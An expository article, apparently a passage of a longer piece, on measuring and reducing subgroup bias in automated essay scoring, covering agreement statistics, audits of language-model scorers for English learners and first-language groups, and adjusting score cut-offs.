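# Reducing Subgroup Bias in Automated Scoring: Adjusted Cut-offs, Fairness-Aware Training and Reinforcement Learning

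## How automated scoring works and how group differences are measured

In automated scoring, a computer model that imitates human raters grades essays or short written answers. School systems, language tests and admissions tests all use it, increasingly so. *Digital Module 18* (Lottridge, Burkhardt and Boyer, 2020), an introductory course for measurement specialists, attributes this growth to faster and cheaper scoring.

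A scoring model can agree closely with human raters overall and still score one subgroup of students too low or too high. A subgroup here means students who share a recorded characteristic, such as first language, race, gender, disability, or status as an English learner (a student still acquiring English). *Building Better Open-Source Tools to Support Fairness in Automated Scoring* (Madnani, Loukina and colleagues, 2017) cites several studies in which models performed differently for test-takers with different native languages or with disabilities. Researchers have proposed remedies that change the data, change how the model learns, or move the cut-offs that turn the model's output into a grade.

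### From an essay to a grade

Texas has documented its procedure in unusual detail. The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9.7 million responses to the state's reading and language arts tests, including 458,201 essays by tenth graders. One of those essays would have gone through these steps.

The testing programme first writes a rubric, which describes the work that earns each score. The rubric expresses the construct, the knowledge or skill the test is meant to measure. In Texas, raters score essays on two dimensions, Ideas from 0 to 3 and Conventions (grammar, spelling and the like) from 0 to 2. Two trained raters read each essay independently and the programme adds their scores, so Ideas runs from 0 to 6 and Conventions from 0 to 4. If the raters differ by more than a point, an expert reads the essay and the expert's score counts double. The scoring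 model is trained to predict the resulting human score, so it also learns any bias the raters share.

The contractor, Cambium Assessment, then trained its engine on human-scored essays. It used 70% of them to fit the models, 15% to combine the models, and the remaining 15% to test the result. The engine represents each essay by features that measure its writing quality (syntax, spelling, paragraphing, sentence variety) and its meaning. Cambium first trained the engine on field tests from earlier years, then retrained it during the testing window on a random sample of that spring's responses.

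For each dimension of the rubric the engine contains two models, one imitating the first rater and one the second. Each gives a probability to every score the rater could award. To get the probability of a total score s, the engine multiplies the probabilities for every pair of scores that adds up to s, and sums the products:

$$P(s) = \sum_k P_1(k)\,P_2(s-k)$$

Suppose the first model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 to Ideas scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the second assigns 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.1. The sum of the two models' scores then has a 0.36 probability of being 3, and a 0.23 probability each of being 2 or 4. The engine awards the most probable total, 3, for Ideas. It scores Conventions the same way and adds the two results.

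The reported score does not always come from the engine. Texas sends human raters a random sample of about a tenth of responses as a check, along with responses that look unusual and those where a separate statistical model predicts that the engine will disagree with a human. The human score then becomes the reported one, as happened with 23.6% of the tenth-grade essays. Fixed rules also assign some zeros with no human reading, for instance to essays that have fewer than nine words or are written mainly in Spanish. The Spanish rule affected only about 0.1% of essays, but it is clearly relevant to English learners, and the agency's agreement statistics exclude such responses.

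The Texas engine is a classifier, which chooses one grade from a list. A regression model instead predicts a single continuous number. The best-known example is e-rater, the engine used by Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, a graduate admissions test. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE Issue and Argument Prompts* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2012) describes its models as a set of feature weights plus an intercept, a constant added to every prediction. To report whole grades, the programme needs cut-offs on the continuous scale. Ordinary rounding puts them at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and so on, so two essays with nearly equal predictions of 2.47 and 2.53 would receive a 2 and a 3. Developers can instead choose cut-offs that maximise agreement with human raters.

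The placement of the cut-offs matters because regression predictions tend to cluster towards the middle of the scale. *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (McCaffrey, Casabianca and colleagues, 2021), ETS's guidance on scoring written and spoken answers, reports a case in which human scores had a standard deviation of 0.96 and the engine's scores had one of 0.70. After rounding, the engine gave more middle grades and fewer 1s and 5s than the raters did.

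To score an essay with a prompted language model, the operator gives a general-purpose model the rubric, the essay and written instructions, and the model returns a grade as text. This method needs no fitted weights or cut-offs, so human scores may be used only to check the output. The checks have hardly changed. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* (2026) evaluates language-model grades with the same agreement statistics that researchers apply to older engines. The choice of remedies for bias does change, because moving a cut-off requires a continuous score or a set of probabilities, and a model that returns only a grade such as "3" doesn't provide either.

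### Measuring agreement with human raters

Evaluations of scoring models rely mainly on two statistics, which we can compute for a small invented example. In this example, eight students, four of them English learners, write essays that human raters and a machine score from 1 to 4. The scoring error is the machine score minus the human score.

| Essay | Group | Human score | Machine score | Scoring error |
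|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | English learner | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | English learner | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | English learner | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| D | English learner | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| E | Other | 2 | 3 | +1 |
| F | Other | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| G | Other | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| H | Other | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Machine and human agree exactly on six essays out of eight, or 75%. That figure treats a one-point disagreement and a three-point disagreement alike, and it gives credit for agreement that would arise by luck. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) deals with both problems. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) writes it in its usual form:

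$$\text{QWK} = 1 - \frac{\sum w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = (i-j)^2$$

Here O is the number of essays with human score i and machine score j, and E is the number expected if the machine scores were shuffled at random among the essays. The weight w is the squared difference between the two scores, so a two-point disagreement counts four times as much as a one-point one. (Some versions divide every weight by a constant, which cancels out.) In the example, two essays are off by one point each, so the top of the fraction is 2. For the bottom, pairing every human score with every machine score gives 64 squared differences that add up to 112, and dividing by the number of essays, eight, gives 14. QWK is therefore 1 − 2/14, or 0.86. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

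An equivalent formula handles continuous scores without rounding:

$$\text{QWK} = \frac{2\,\text{Cov}(M,H)}{\text{Var}(M)+\text{Var}(H)+(\bar M-\bar H)^2}$$

With the covariance and variances divided by the number of essays, the example gives 2(0.75)/(1.00 + 0.75 + 0), again 0.86. This version comes from the documentation of RSMTool, a free, open-source program from ETS that Madnani and colleagues described in 2017. A researcher supplies human-scored responses and their features, and RSMTool fits a regression model, tests it on held-out responses and reports the results for each subgroup the researcher names. RSMTool's *Evaluation Metrics* notes that versions before 7.0 rounded continuous scores before computing QWK, so QWK for the same unrounded scores will differ between older and newer versions.

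QWK does not register whether the machine is too harsh or too generous. The standardized mean difference (SMD) does. In its human–machine form it is the average machine score minus the average human score, divided by a pooled standard deviation:

$$\text{SMD} = \frac{\bar M-\bar H}{\sqrt{(s_H^2+s_M^2)/2}}$$

If we now divide by seven, one less than the number of essays, the variance is 0.857 for the human scores and 1.143 for the machine scores, so the pooled standard deviation is exactly 1. Both averages are 2.5, so the SMD for all eight essays is 0. However, an overall SMD near zero is easy to achieve. Ramineni and colleagues explain that developers set the intercept of a model built for a single essay topic so that its average score equals the human average.

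### Score gaps and scoring errors

The subgroup averages look quite different. Human raters gave the English learners an average of 2.0 and the other students 3.0, a score gap of one point. The machine gave them 1.75 and 3.25, a gap of a point and a half. The average scoring error was −0.25 for English learners and +0.25 for the others. These quantities obey a simple identity:

machine score gap = human score gap + difference in average scoring error

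or 1.5 = 1.0 + 0.5. A machine that copied every human score would have no scoring error at all, and it would still show the one-point gap. A score gap in machine grades is therefore weak evidence about the machine until one knows the human gap.

The literature blurs this distinction, partly because it uses the SMD for both quantities. The SMD between the two groups' human scores is 1.22 (one point divided by 0.82, the standard deviation pooled over the groups). The SMD between machine and human scores for English learners is −0.25. A note in the GRE evaluation, for example, describes the statistic as a difference between subgroups' average scores, but the accompanying results compare e-rater with human raters within each subgroup.

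The size of an SMD also depends on which standard deviation is in the denominator. When RSMTool computes a human–machine SMD for a subgroup, it uses the standard deviation of the whole population, which puts all the groups on one scale. Current versions also divide by the human standard deviation alone by default, which would change the −0.25 in the example to −0.27. In version 7.0, the developers replaced the SMD in the standard subgroup report with a difference between standardized means, because the SMD was very sensitive to the distribution of scores. The new measure converts human and machine scores separately into standard-deviation units, using the average and spread of all responses, and then averages the difference within each subgroup. The English learners in the example are 0.54 standard deviations below the overall human average and 0.70 below the overall machine average, so the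 result is −0.16. This measure removes the part of the original −0.25 that came from the machine's wider spread of scores.

A gap between groups in human scores may or may not be unfair. Madnani and colleagues call a test fair when score differences come only from differences in the skills the test is meant to measure. They consider it legitimate for test-takers whose first language uses the Roman alphabet to have an advantage on a test of English comprehension, because that advantage is relevant to what the test measures. They also expect some differences between subgroups because schooling and money are unequally distributed, and they ask testing programmes to investigate any difference large enough to have practical consequences.

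People who call a scoring system fair may mean any of three things:

- Equal work gets equal scores: two responses of the same quality receive the same machine score whoever wrote them.
- Average error is equal across groups: the machine is no harsher or more generous to one group than to another, relative to human raters.
- Outcomes are equal across groups: each group receives the same average score, or the same share of passing grades.

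The machine in the example meets none of the criteria. Human raters gave essays B, C and E a 2, but the machine gave the two English learners a 1 and a 2 and the other student a 3. Correcting the two errors would give equal scores for equal work, as human raters judge it, and would equalise average error, but the groups' average scores would still differ by one point. By the identity above, no machine can equalise both average error and average scores when the human averages differ, so anyone proposing a remedy has to choose between them.

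Equal scores for equal work can also conflict with equal average error. Regression pulls scores towards the middle, and in an extreme case a machine might raise every human score of 1 to a 2, lower every 4 to a 3, and copy the rest. This machine treats equal human scores identically in both groups. But if each group has four essays, and the only 1 belongs to an English learner and the only 4 to another student, the average error is +0.25 for English learners and −0.25 for the other students.

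RSMTool implements three related checks that Loukina, Madnani and Zechner proposed in 2019, and *Automated Essay Scoring and Language Certification* (2026) applies them to a French test. Each measures the share of variation in error that group membership explains. Overall score accuracy uses squared error, overall score difference uses signed error, and conditional score difference uses signed error among responses with the same human score. In the example, the average squared error is 0.25 in both groups, so group membership explains none of the variation in squared error, but it explains 25% of the variation in signed error. Equal accuracy is therefore a weak guarantee, since a model can be equally inaccurate for two groups while favouring one of them. The conditional check comes closest to testing whether equal work receives equal scores, but it relies on human ratings, which are not fully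 reliable. McCaffrey and colleagues suggest comparing responses with equal true scores (the average over many equivalent ratings) instead.

### The customary limits

Most evaluations take their limit for an acceptable discrepancy from *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* (2012). Williamson, Xi and Breyer, who worked at ETS, wrote its guidelines for automated scoring that complements human scoring on high-stakes tests.

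| Measure | Customary limit | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Human–machine QWK | At least 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Loss of agreement (human–human QWK minus human–machine QWK) | No more than 0.10 | Needs a second human rating |
| Human–machine SMD, all students | No more than 0.15 in either direction | 0.00 |
| Human–machine SMD, each subgroup | No more than 0.10 in either direction | −0.25 and +0.25 |

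The subgroup limit is the least settled of the four. Ramineni, Williamson and colleagues applied a limit of 0.10 to every subgroup in the GRE evaluation and described values of 0.05 or below as desirable. The 2021 ETS guidance cites the same framework but gives "0.10 or 0.15" as the common values.

The limits rest more on convention than on any demonstrated effect on students. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, trace 0.70 to the idea that the model should account for roughly half the variance in scores (0.70 squared is 0.49). McCaffrey and colleagues add that testing programmes often require the same 0.70 for human raters' reliability, and that experience at ETS and elsewhere suggests the limits have prevented serious problems. They also hold that no single threshold suits every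 test, because more depends on the machine score when the stakes are high or when it replaces a human rating.

The GRE evaluation, which drew on more than 750,000 essays from 2006 and 2007, shows why subgroups need a separate limit. Overall, e-rater met the limits comfortably, with average SMDs of 0.01 on one type of essay and 0.02 on the other. Yet it gave test-takers in China higher scores than human raters did, by as much as 0.60 standard deviations on the first type, and gave African American test-takers lower scores, by as much as 0.18 on the second. ETS therefore used e-rater only to check the human score. If the two scores were within half a point of each other, the human score stood; otherwise a second person read the essay and the programme averaged the two human scores. The researchers found no subgroup differences of concern under this arrangement, but they expected 41% of the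 first type of essay and 47% of the second to need more than one human rating.

The same limits now apply to systems that rely much less on human raters. In Texas, the scoring engine alone scored more than 70% of responses. The state flags an essay question if the QWK for its total score falls below 0.70 or its SMD exceeds 0.15, and it checks each rubric dimension for a drop in agreement of more than 0.10. *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement* applies the 0.70 standard to prompted language models and treats values above 0.80 as strong agreement.

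In practice, missing a limit more often prompts an investigation than decides its outcome. McCaffrey and colleagues describe a test with five short-answer questions. On two of them the engine's QWK was only 0.63 and 0.60, but two human raters agreed even less (0.59 and 0.55), and the evaluation raised no major concern about either question. When the programme compared racial and ethnic groups, two questions had an SMD above 0.10. It kept the one with an SMD of 0.12 because the group was small and a review of the question found no substantive problem. It dropped the one with an SMD of 0.145 from reported scores because the group was large, the effect on its members' scores was substantial, reviewers found the wording troublesome, and the engine's QWK was 0.50, compared with 0.85 for human raters. For small groups, the guidance recommends a confidence interval around the difference, since a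 few unusual essays can move it past 0.10 in either direction.

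## How a scoring model can widen differences between groups

Several audits have found models that imitate human raters but slightly widen the score gap those raters found between two groups, usually to the disadvantage of the group the raters already scored lower. This is partly because of the quantity that training minimises.

### Why a small group has little influence on training

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its average error on human-scored responses is as small as possible. Write ℓ for the error on one response, for example the squared difference between the machine score and the human score. Over n responses the average error is

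$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i$$

Now sort the responses by group. If group g wrote n_g of them and its own average error is R_g, the same quantity becomes

$$R = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,R_g \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \nabla R = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\nabla R_g$$

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, the list of numbers showing how the error would change if each parameter moved slightly. Training uses the gradient to adjust the parameters in small steps that reduce the error. *BRIDGE the Gap* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this decomposition to explain why models score able English learners too low. If a group supplies 9% of the responses, its gradient is multiplied by 0.09, so the other 91% largely determine how the parameters change.

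An invented case shows the effect in numbers. Suppose English learners are 8.6% of students, a model scores them half a point too low on average, and it scores everyone else correctly on average. Suppose also that the only thing training can still change is a constant c added to every score. The part of the average squared error that depends on c is

$$0.086\,(c-0.5)^2 + 0.914\,c^2$$

which is smallest at c = 0.086 × 0.5 = 0.043. Training therefore makes up less than a tenth of the English learners' shortfall and leaves them 0.457 points too low. With two groups of equal size it would choose c = 0.25, and each group would be a quarter of a point off in opposite directions.

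This calculation counts every essay equally, and the small group loses out because one constant has to serve both groups. A model flexible enough to correct one group's scores without changing the other's would not have this conflict, however small the group. Modern neural networks are very flexible, and with them the problem is more often a lack of examples. Wang and colleagues worked with short written answers from California's eighth-grade science test, which human raters score 0, 1 or 2. English learners wrote about 14.2% of the answers, and on the median question only 3.76% of English learners earned a 2. At those rates, a training sample of 1,400 answers contains seven or eight top-scoring answers by English learners, which gives a model very little to learn from.

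### False high scores and false low scores

Bias amplification is a machine score gap larger than the gap in the human scores. In the earlier example of eight essays, a human gap of one point became a machine gap of a point and a half, so the amplification was half a point. Wang and colleagues measure it in the share of each group that reaches a high score. If p is that share, then

$$\text{BiasAmp} = \big[p_{\text{machine}}(\text{other}) - p_{\text{machine}}(\text{EL})\big] - \big[p_{\text{human}}(\text{other}) - p_{\text{human}}(\text{EL})\big]$$

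where EL stands for English learners. A positive value means that the machine has widened the gap.

Only two kinds of error can move a group's share of high scores. A false high is a high machine score for a response that human raters scored lower, and a false low is the reverse. With FH and FL as the shares of all the group's responses that fall into each category, the machine's share of high scores is the human share plus FH minus FL. Substituting this for both groups gives

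$$\text{BiasAmp} = \big[FH_{\text{other}} - FH_{\text{EL}}\big] + \big[FL_{\text{EL}} - FL_{\text{other}}\big]$$

The machine can therefore amplify a gap by being too generous to the larger group, too harsh to English learners, or both. Some invented figures:

| | Other students | English learners |
|---|---|---|
| High scores from human raters | 30% | 10% |
| False highs | 4% | 1% |
| False lows | 3% | 4% |
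| High scores from the machine | 31% | 7% |

The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 24. Of the four added points, three come from the difference in false highs and one from the difference in false lows.

The formula can understate the harm to able English learners because it divides by the size of the whole group. Human raters gave high scores to 10 of every 100 English learners, and the machine missed four of those 10. Of every 100 other students, 30 received high scores from human raters, and the machine missed three of them. A high-scoring English learner was therefore four times as likely to lose the high score, although the false-low rates in the table, 4% and 3%, are nearly equal. The measure can also be zero when large errors in opposite directions cancel.

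On real data, the amplification was small and consistent. Wang and colleagues took five science questions with about 200,000 answers each and trained a separate scorer for each question. Each scorer was BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018 and researchers still adapt for scoring. To imitate a test with little data, they trained on only about 1,400 answers per question, and they repeated the training ten times from different random starting points. On every question the model widened the gap in top scores by between 0.7 and 1.6 percentage points, or 3.4% to 9.0% of the gap already in the human scores. The gap in average scores grew by between 0.003 and 0.028 points on the two-point scale.

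These figures show that models trained on small samples amplify differences between groups, but they do not isolate the cause, because the share of English learners stayed the same throughout. The paper's main proposal, BRIDGE, generates additional high-scoring answers in the style of English learners, which tests more directly whether a shortage of such answers is the cause.

### Shrinkage towards a group's average

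A model can treat groups differently even when it has plenty of data on both. An essay's features predict its human score only imperfectly, so the best prediction under squared error lies between the score the features suggest and the average for similar essays. This is why machine scores cluster towards the middle of the scale. If the writing reveals the writer's group, the model can pull its prediction towards that group's average.

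Suppose a model pulls every prediction 20% of the way from the human score H to the average for the writer's group, μ:

$$M = H + 0.2\,(\mu - H)$$

English learners average 2.5 and other students 3.2. One student from each group writes an essay that human raters score 5, and the model moves each score 20% of the way toward the student's group average. The English learner's essay receives 5 + 0.2(2.5 − 5) = 4.50 and the other student's receives 5 + 0.2(3.2 − 5) = 4.64. The difference of 0.14 is 20% of the 0.7-point gap between the group averages, and it is the same at every human score. If the cut-off for a reported 5 were 4.6, the English learner would miss it and the other student would get a 5.

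The usual checks would not detect this. Within each group, essays above the average lose as many points as essays below it gain, so the average error and the human–machine SMD are zero for both English learners and the others. The gap between the groups' average machine scores is still 0.7, so that measure shows no amplification either. The difference appears only in a comparison of essays with equal human scores.

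A model that pulls every prediction towards a single overall average has the opposite fault, like the earlier machine that raised every 1 and lowered every 4: it gives equal essays equal scores but is on average too generous to the lower-scoring group. If English learners are one student in seven, the overall average is 3.1:

| Predictions move 20% towards | English learner's essay (human score 5) | Other student's essay (human score 5) | Average error, English learners | Average error, others |
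|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average of the writer's group | 4.50 | 4.64 | 0 | 0 |
| The overall average | 4.62 | 4.62 | +0.12 | −0.02 |

A model can shrink scores towards group averages without being given each student's group, as long as the text carries that information. Wang and colleagues found that it does. Using answers with the same human score, they tested whether a simple linear classifier could separate English learners from other students based on BERT's internal representation of the text. Given one answer from each group, the classifier would pick out the English learner's about 80% of the time (79% to 83%, depending on the question), compared with 50% for guessing.

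### Audits of an earlier generation of models

Two audits from 2024 both looked for such differences in PERSUADE, a public collection of about 25,000 persuasive essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Human raters scored the essays from 1 to 6. The models in both audits are now several generations old, so the results are historical, but few later audits have compared groups in as much detail.

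Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, trained XLNet, a 2019 language model that can read long texts, to score essays and tested it on 10,356 essays it had not seen. Its scores agreed with the human scores more closely than two human raters' scores agreed with each other (QWK of 0.864 versus 0.745). It matched the human score exactly on 67.2% of essays, and its overall SMD was −0.01. Kwako and Ormerod then weighted the essays so that the groups being compared had the same distribution of human scores, and measured how far the model's scores for the two groups still differed.

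| Comparison at equal human scores | Difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Female students compared with male students | +0.06 |
| Black students compared with White students | −0.07 |
| Economically disadvantaged students compared with others | −0.10 |
| English learners compared with others | −0.10 |
| Students with disabilities compared with others | −0.07 |

Each difference is in the same direction as the gap in the human scores. Kwako and Ormerod judged the first two statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but not those for economic disadvantage or English-learner status. The difference for English learners may still be real. On all eleven essay topics with a full set of comparisons, the machine gave English learners lower scores than other students with equal human scores, by between 0.09 and 0.37 standard deviations. No single-topic difference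 was significant, but lower scores on all eleven topics would be unusual if the true difference were zero.

The study also tested whether the features that XLNet used for scoring contained information about the writer's group. The researchers froze the scoring model and trained a simple classifier to predict each student's group from the model's features. The predictions were mostly weak, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.4 or less, but kappa reached 0.75 for English-learner status on one topic, distance learning. On that topic, the machine scored English learners 0.28 standard deviations lower than other students with equal human scores. Shrinkage towards group averages would produce both results, although Kwako and Ormerod caution that a model's features can contain information that doesn't affect its scores.

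The second audit, *Unveiling the Tapestry of Automated Essay Scoring* (Yang, Raković and colleagues, 2024), compared nine scoring methods on 20,626 of the essays, covering 12 topics. It used the error measures available in RSMTool, which give the share of variation in scoring error that group membership explains. The table shows the results on English-learner status for the five methods trained and tested on the same topic.

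| Method | Average QWK | Topics (of 12) with a significant difference in signed error | The same, among essays with equal human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, first three layers only | 0.81 | 0 | 1 |
| Neural network reading words, then sentences | 0.79 | 0 | 1 |
| BERT trained to rank essays as well as score them | 0.78 | 0 | 1 |
| SKIPFLOW, a neural network that models coherence | 0.74 | 7 | 1 |
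| Support vector machine with hand-built features | 0.73 | 2 | 1 |

SKIPFLOW and the support vector machine, an older kind of statistical model, agreed with human raters about equally well. But SKIPFLOW's signed errors differed significantly between English learners and others on seven topics, while the support vector machine's differed significantly on only two. QWK, which measures agreement with human raters, is therefore a poor guide to how evenly a method treats groups.

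The last column shows the same topic for all five methods, the one with the highest share of English learners (about 28%). On this topic, English-learner status explained 32% of the variation in SKIPFLOW's signed error, but only 4% once the human score was taken into account. Most of the difference was therefore associated with the human scores, as happens when a model pulls everyone's scores towards one average. For the three most accurate methods, group membership explained no significant part of the signed error overall, but it explained 6% to 8% among essays with equal human scores, which is the pattern of shrinkage towards group averages. The match is only suggestive, because these measures give the size of a difference but not its direction.

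The lack of significant results elsewhere is weak evidence of fairness, because English learners made up less than 8% of the writers on nine of the twelve topics and numbered only about 30 on one. However, two other topics had more than 400 English learners each, and no method showed a significant difference there either among essays with the same human score.

Yang and colleagues' main conclusion is that models trained for a single topic showed bias related to economic status more often than models trained on other topics. On two of the three measures, this conclusion depends heavily on one method, SKIPFLOW, which produced all ten of the single-topic models' significant results in squared error and ten of their twelve in signed error. The third measure, error at equal human scores, supports the conclusion more broadly, because four of the five single-topic methods showed bias on at least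 two topics.

### Language models and the writer's first language

Audits of larger language models have concentrated on first language, and their results are harder to interpret. In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested whether a general-purpose model that grades from written instructions recognises a writer's demographics, and whether its scoring errors are related to that recognition. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, nearly 5,600 PERSUADE essays on six topics. In separate sessions, the model guessed the writer's gender, guessed whether the writer was a native speaker of English, and scored the essay using the rubric and three scored examples. The researchers ran each task five times with reworded instructions and combined the answers.

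GPT-4o guessed the writer's gender for only 4% to 14% of the essays on each topic, but it guessed first language for almost every essay and was right 82% of the time on average. Native speakers wrote about 90% of the essays, so a model that always answered "native" would have been right more often. GPT-4o did better than that rule on only one of the six topics, distance learning, where a quarter of the writers were non-native speakers and it was right 86% of the time. This was also the topic on which XLNet's features revealed English-learner status.

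Agreement with human raters was moderate (QWK 0.629). When GPT-4o correctly identified the writer's language background, that background explained 9.3% of the variation in scoring error among essays with equal human scores. When it guessed wrongly or answered "uncertain", background explained no significant share, but there were far fewer of these essays, which makes a difference harder to detect. In a regression covering all six topics, correct identification was associated with a shift in scoring error that was 0.50 points larger for non-native than for native speakers. The coefficient alone does not show that non-native speakers lost marks. Some of the regressions contain negative average errors, so the error must be signed, and a shift could make scores more or less accurate.

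The result also does not show that recognition caused the errors, because GPT-4o made its guesses in a separate session and did not have them when it scored the essays. The non-native writers it identified correctly are probably those whose English was most visibly non-native, and a scorer might misjudge such essays without representing the writer's background at all. The study found almost no differences in error by gender.

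The largest audit by first language, *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (Gayed, 2026), tested Gemma 3, an open 27-billion-parameter model from Google, after further training on 480 human-scored essays. The test set was 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants, with 1,100 from each of 11 first languages. None of the eight test topics had appeared in the training essays. The public data give only a band for each essay (low, medium or high), which ETS derived from the raters' scores. The model placed 77.8% of the essays in the right band, with a QWK of 0.702, and was off by two bands on only two essays.

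Gemma gave its own scores in half-point steps, so Gayed could compare essays within a band. In every band, essays by German, French, Italian and Spanish speakers scored higher on average than essays by Japanese, Korean and Chinese speakers. The average gap on a five-point scale was 0.33 points among medium essays, 0.30 among high ones and 0.21 among low ones. The table gives each language's average offset within bands.

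| First language | Essays in the high band | Offset within bands (standard deviations) | Essays in the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 61.2% | +0.55 | 26 |
| Hindi | 58.4% | +0.29 | 13 |
| French | 41.8% | +0.32 | 23 |
| Spanish | 41.6% | +0.11 | 52 |
| Turkish | 35.8% | −0.01 | 9 |
| Telugu | 31.5% | −0.10 | 7 |
| Italian | 28.5% | −0.01 | 5 |
| Chinese | 25.0% | −0.23 | 83 |
| Korean | 23.0% | −0.34 | 56 |
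| Arabic | 18.1% | −0.24 | 30 |
| Japanese | 17.1% | −0.34 | 50 |

The offsets moved some essays across band boundaries. Of the essays that ETS had rated high, the model also rated high 85.6% of those by German speakers but only 51.6% of those by Japanese speakers, and it rated nearly all the rest medium. In the low band it was more accurate for East Asian writers (66.0%) than for European writers (48.3%), because it tended to place the Europeans' essays in a higher band. An audit of overall accuracy alone would have found almost no difference, since the model was right on 76.5% of the German speakers' essays and 79.1% of the Japanese speakers'.

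A shortage of essays from some groups in the additional training data does not explain the pattern. Korean and Spanish speakers contributed similar numbers of essays but received opposite offsets, and Chinese speakers contributed the most but still scored below average for their bands. The much larger body of text on which Google first trained the model could still be a cause, since Gayed did not examine how much of it came from speakers of each first language.

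Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may respond to features of writing that are associated with a first language but have little to do with quality. Or the European writers may have written better essays than others in the same band, since bands are wide (the high band runs from 4.0 to 5.0). The table gives the second explanation some support. Ranking the languages by their share of high-band essays gives almost the same order as ranking them by offset (rank correlation about 0.96), and a group with many high-band essays probably has more of them near the top of the band. The ranking also fits Hindi and Arabic, which a contrast between Europe and East Asia does not cover. However, shrinkage towards each group's average would produce the same order. The raters' original scores would distinguish between the two explanations, but the public data do not include them.

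Gayed reports that a 2025 study by Liu, Qi and Lu found part of the same pattern in another model. A version of GPT-3.5 trained on TOEFL essays gave all four language groups in the study higher scores than human raters did, with the largest gap for German speakers (a human–machine SMD of +0.29). The two studies used different models and training sets, but both drew on the same essay collection.

### What an SMD of −0.59 measures

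A much larger figure than any of these, an SMD of −0.59 for English learners, is one of the subgroup results in *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems*, a 2025 paper by Christopher Ormerod, who also co-wrote the XLNet audit. The paper is mainly about accuracy. Ormerod annotated the PERSUADE essays, marking spelling and grammar errors and the parts of each argument, and trained language models to score the annotated text. QWK was near 0.86. As remedies for the subgroup differences, the paper proposes adjusted cut-offs, fairness-aware training (changes to the training objective or data that reduce differences in error between groups) and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying to increase a numerical reward.

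If −0.59 is a human–machine SMD, the model scores English learners lower than human raters do, by nearly six times the usual limit of 0.10. If it is instead the gap between English learners' scores and other students' scores, a model that matched every human score would produce about the same number. Published figures for the same essays can show which reading is more plausible.

The check needs the standard deviation of the scores, for which the XLNet results give a lower limit. XLNet missed the human score on 32.8% of the essays, each time by at least one point, so its average squared error was at least 0.328. When the machine and human averages are nearly equal, as they were here, the QWK formula reduces to

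$$1-\text{QWK} = \frac{\text{average squared error}}{\text{Var}(M)+\text{Var}(H)}$$

With a QWK of 0.864, the two variances must add up to at least 0.328/0.136, or 2.41. A typical standard deviation is then about 1.10 points (the square root of half that sum), or slightly more if some errors exceeded one point.

According to Kwako and Ormerod, human raters gave English learners an average score of 2.69 and other students 3.35. This gap of 0.66 points is at most 0.60 standard deviations, almost exactly the size of the reported SMD, so the human scores alone are enough to account for it.

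The figure of −0.59 standard deviations is much less plausible as a scoring error. It equals about −0.65 points, so if most errors were of one point, the model would have had to score roughly two-thirds of English learners' essays a point too low and almost none too high. The gap between the groups would have been about twice as large in the model's scores as in the human scores. XLNet had almost the same QWK on the same collection, but showed a difference of only 0.10 standard deviations between the groups at equal human scores.

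The QWK of 0.86 does not rule out an average error of −0.59 standard deviations for English learners, because they wrote only 8.6% of the essays. Such an error would add at least 0.086 × 0.59², or 0.03, to the average squared error, measured in units of the score variance, and a QWK of 0.86 allows a total of about 0.28. However, −0.59 is very likely to be mainly a score gap, because it closely matches the gap in human scores and the difference in the XLNet audit is much smaller.

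The choice of remedy depends on this interpretation. Raising English learners' scores by 0.59 standard deviations would remove almost the whole difference that human raters found, and the machine would then score English learners far higher than the raters did. If XLNet's results are representative, the part of the difference due to the machine is closer to 0.10 standard deviations, about a sixth of the human gap. Shrinkage of around 17% towards each group's average would be enough to produce a difference of that size.

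## Adjusting the cut-offs that apply to everyone

The simplest correction for a model with a continuous output is to move its cut-offs, the points at which the reported grade changes. The new cut-offs are the same for every student, and neither the model nor its ranking of essays changes.

Suppose human raters grade four essays 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a regression model scores them 1.6, 2.1, 2.9 and 3.3. Rounding gives 2, 2, 3 and 3, so no essay gets a 1 or a 4, even though the model ranked all four correctly. Moving the cut-offs to 1.8, 2.5 and 3.1 recovers all four human grades and raises QWK from 0.67 to 1.

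### Fitting the cut-offs

With real data the procedure has five steps:

1. Train the regression model on human-scored responses.
2. Run it on a second set of human-scored responses, the calibration set, which it did not see in training. (A model fits its own training essays too well, so cut-offs chosen on those essays would correct too little.)
3. Choose starting cut-offs, for example those that give each grade to the same share of calibration essays as the raters did.
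4. Move one cut-off at a time, keeping them in order, and accept any move that raises QWK. Stop when no single move helps.
5. Fix the cut-offs, apply them to a third set of responses, and report agreement and subgroup errors from that set only.

A response's grade is then the lowest grade on the scale plus one for every cut-off that its output exceeds.

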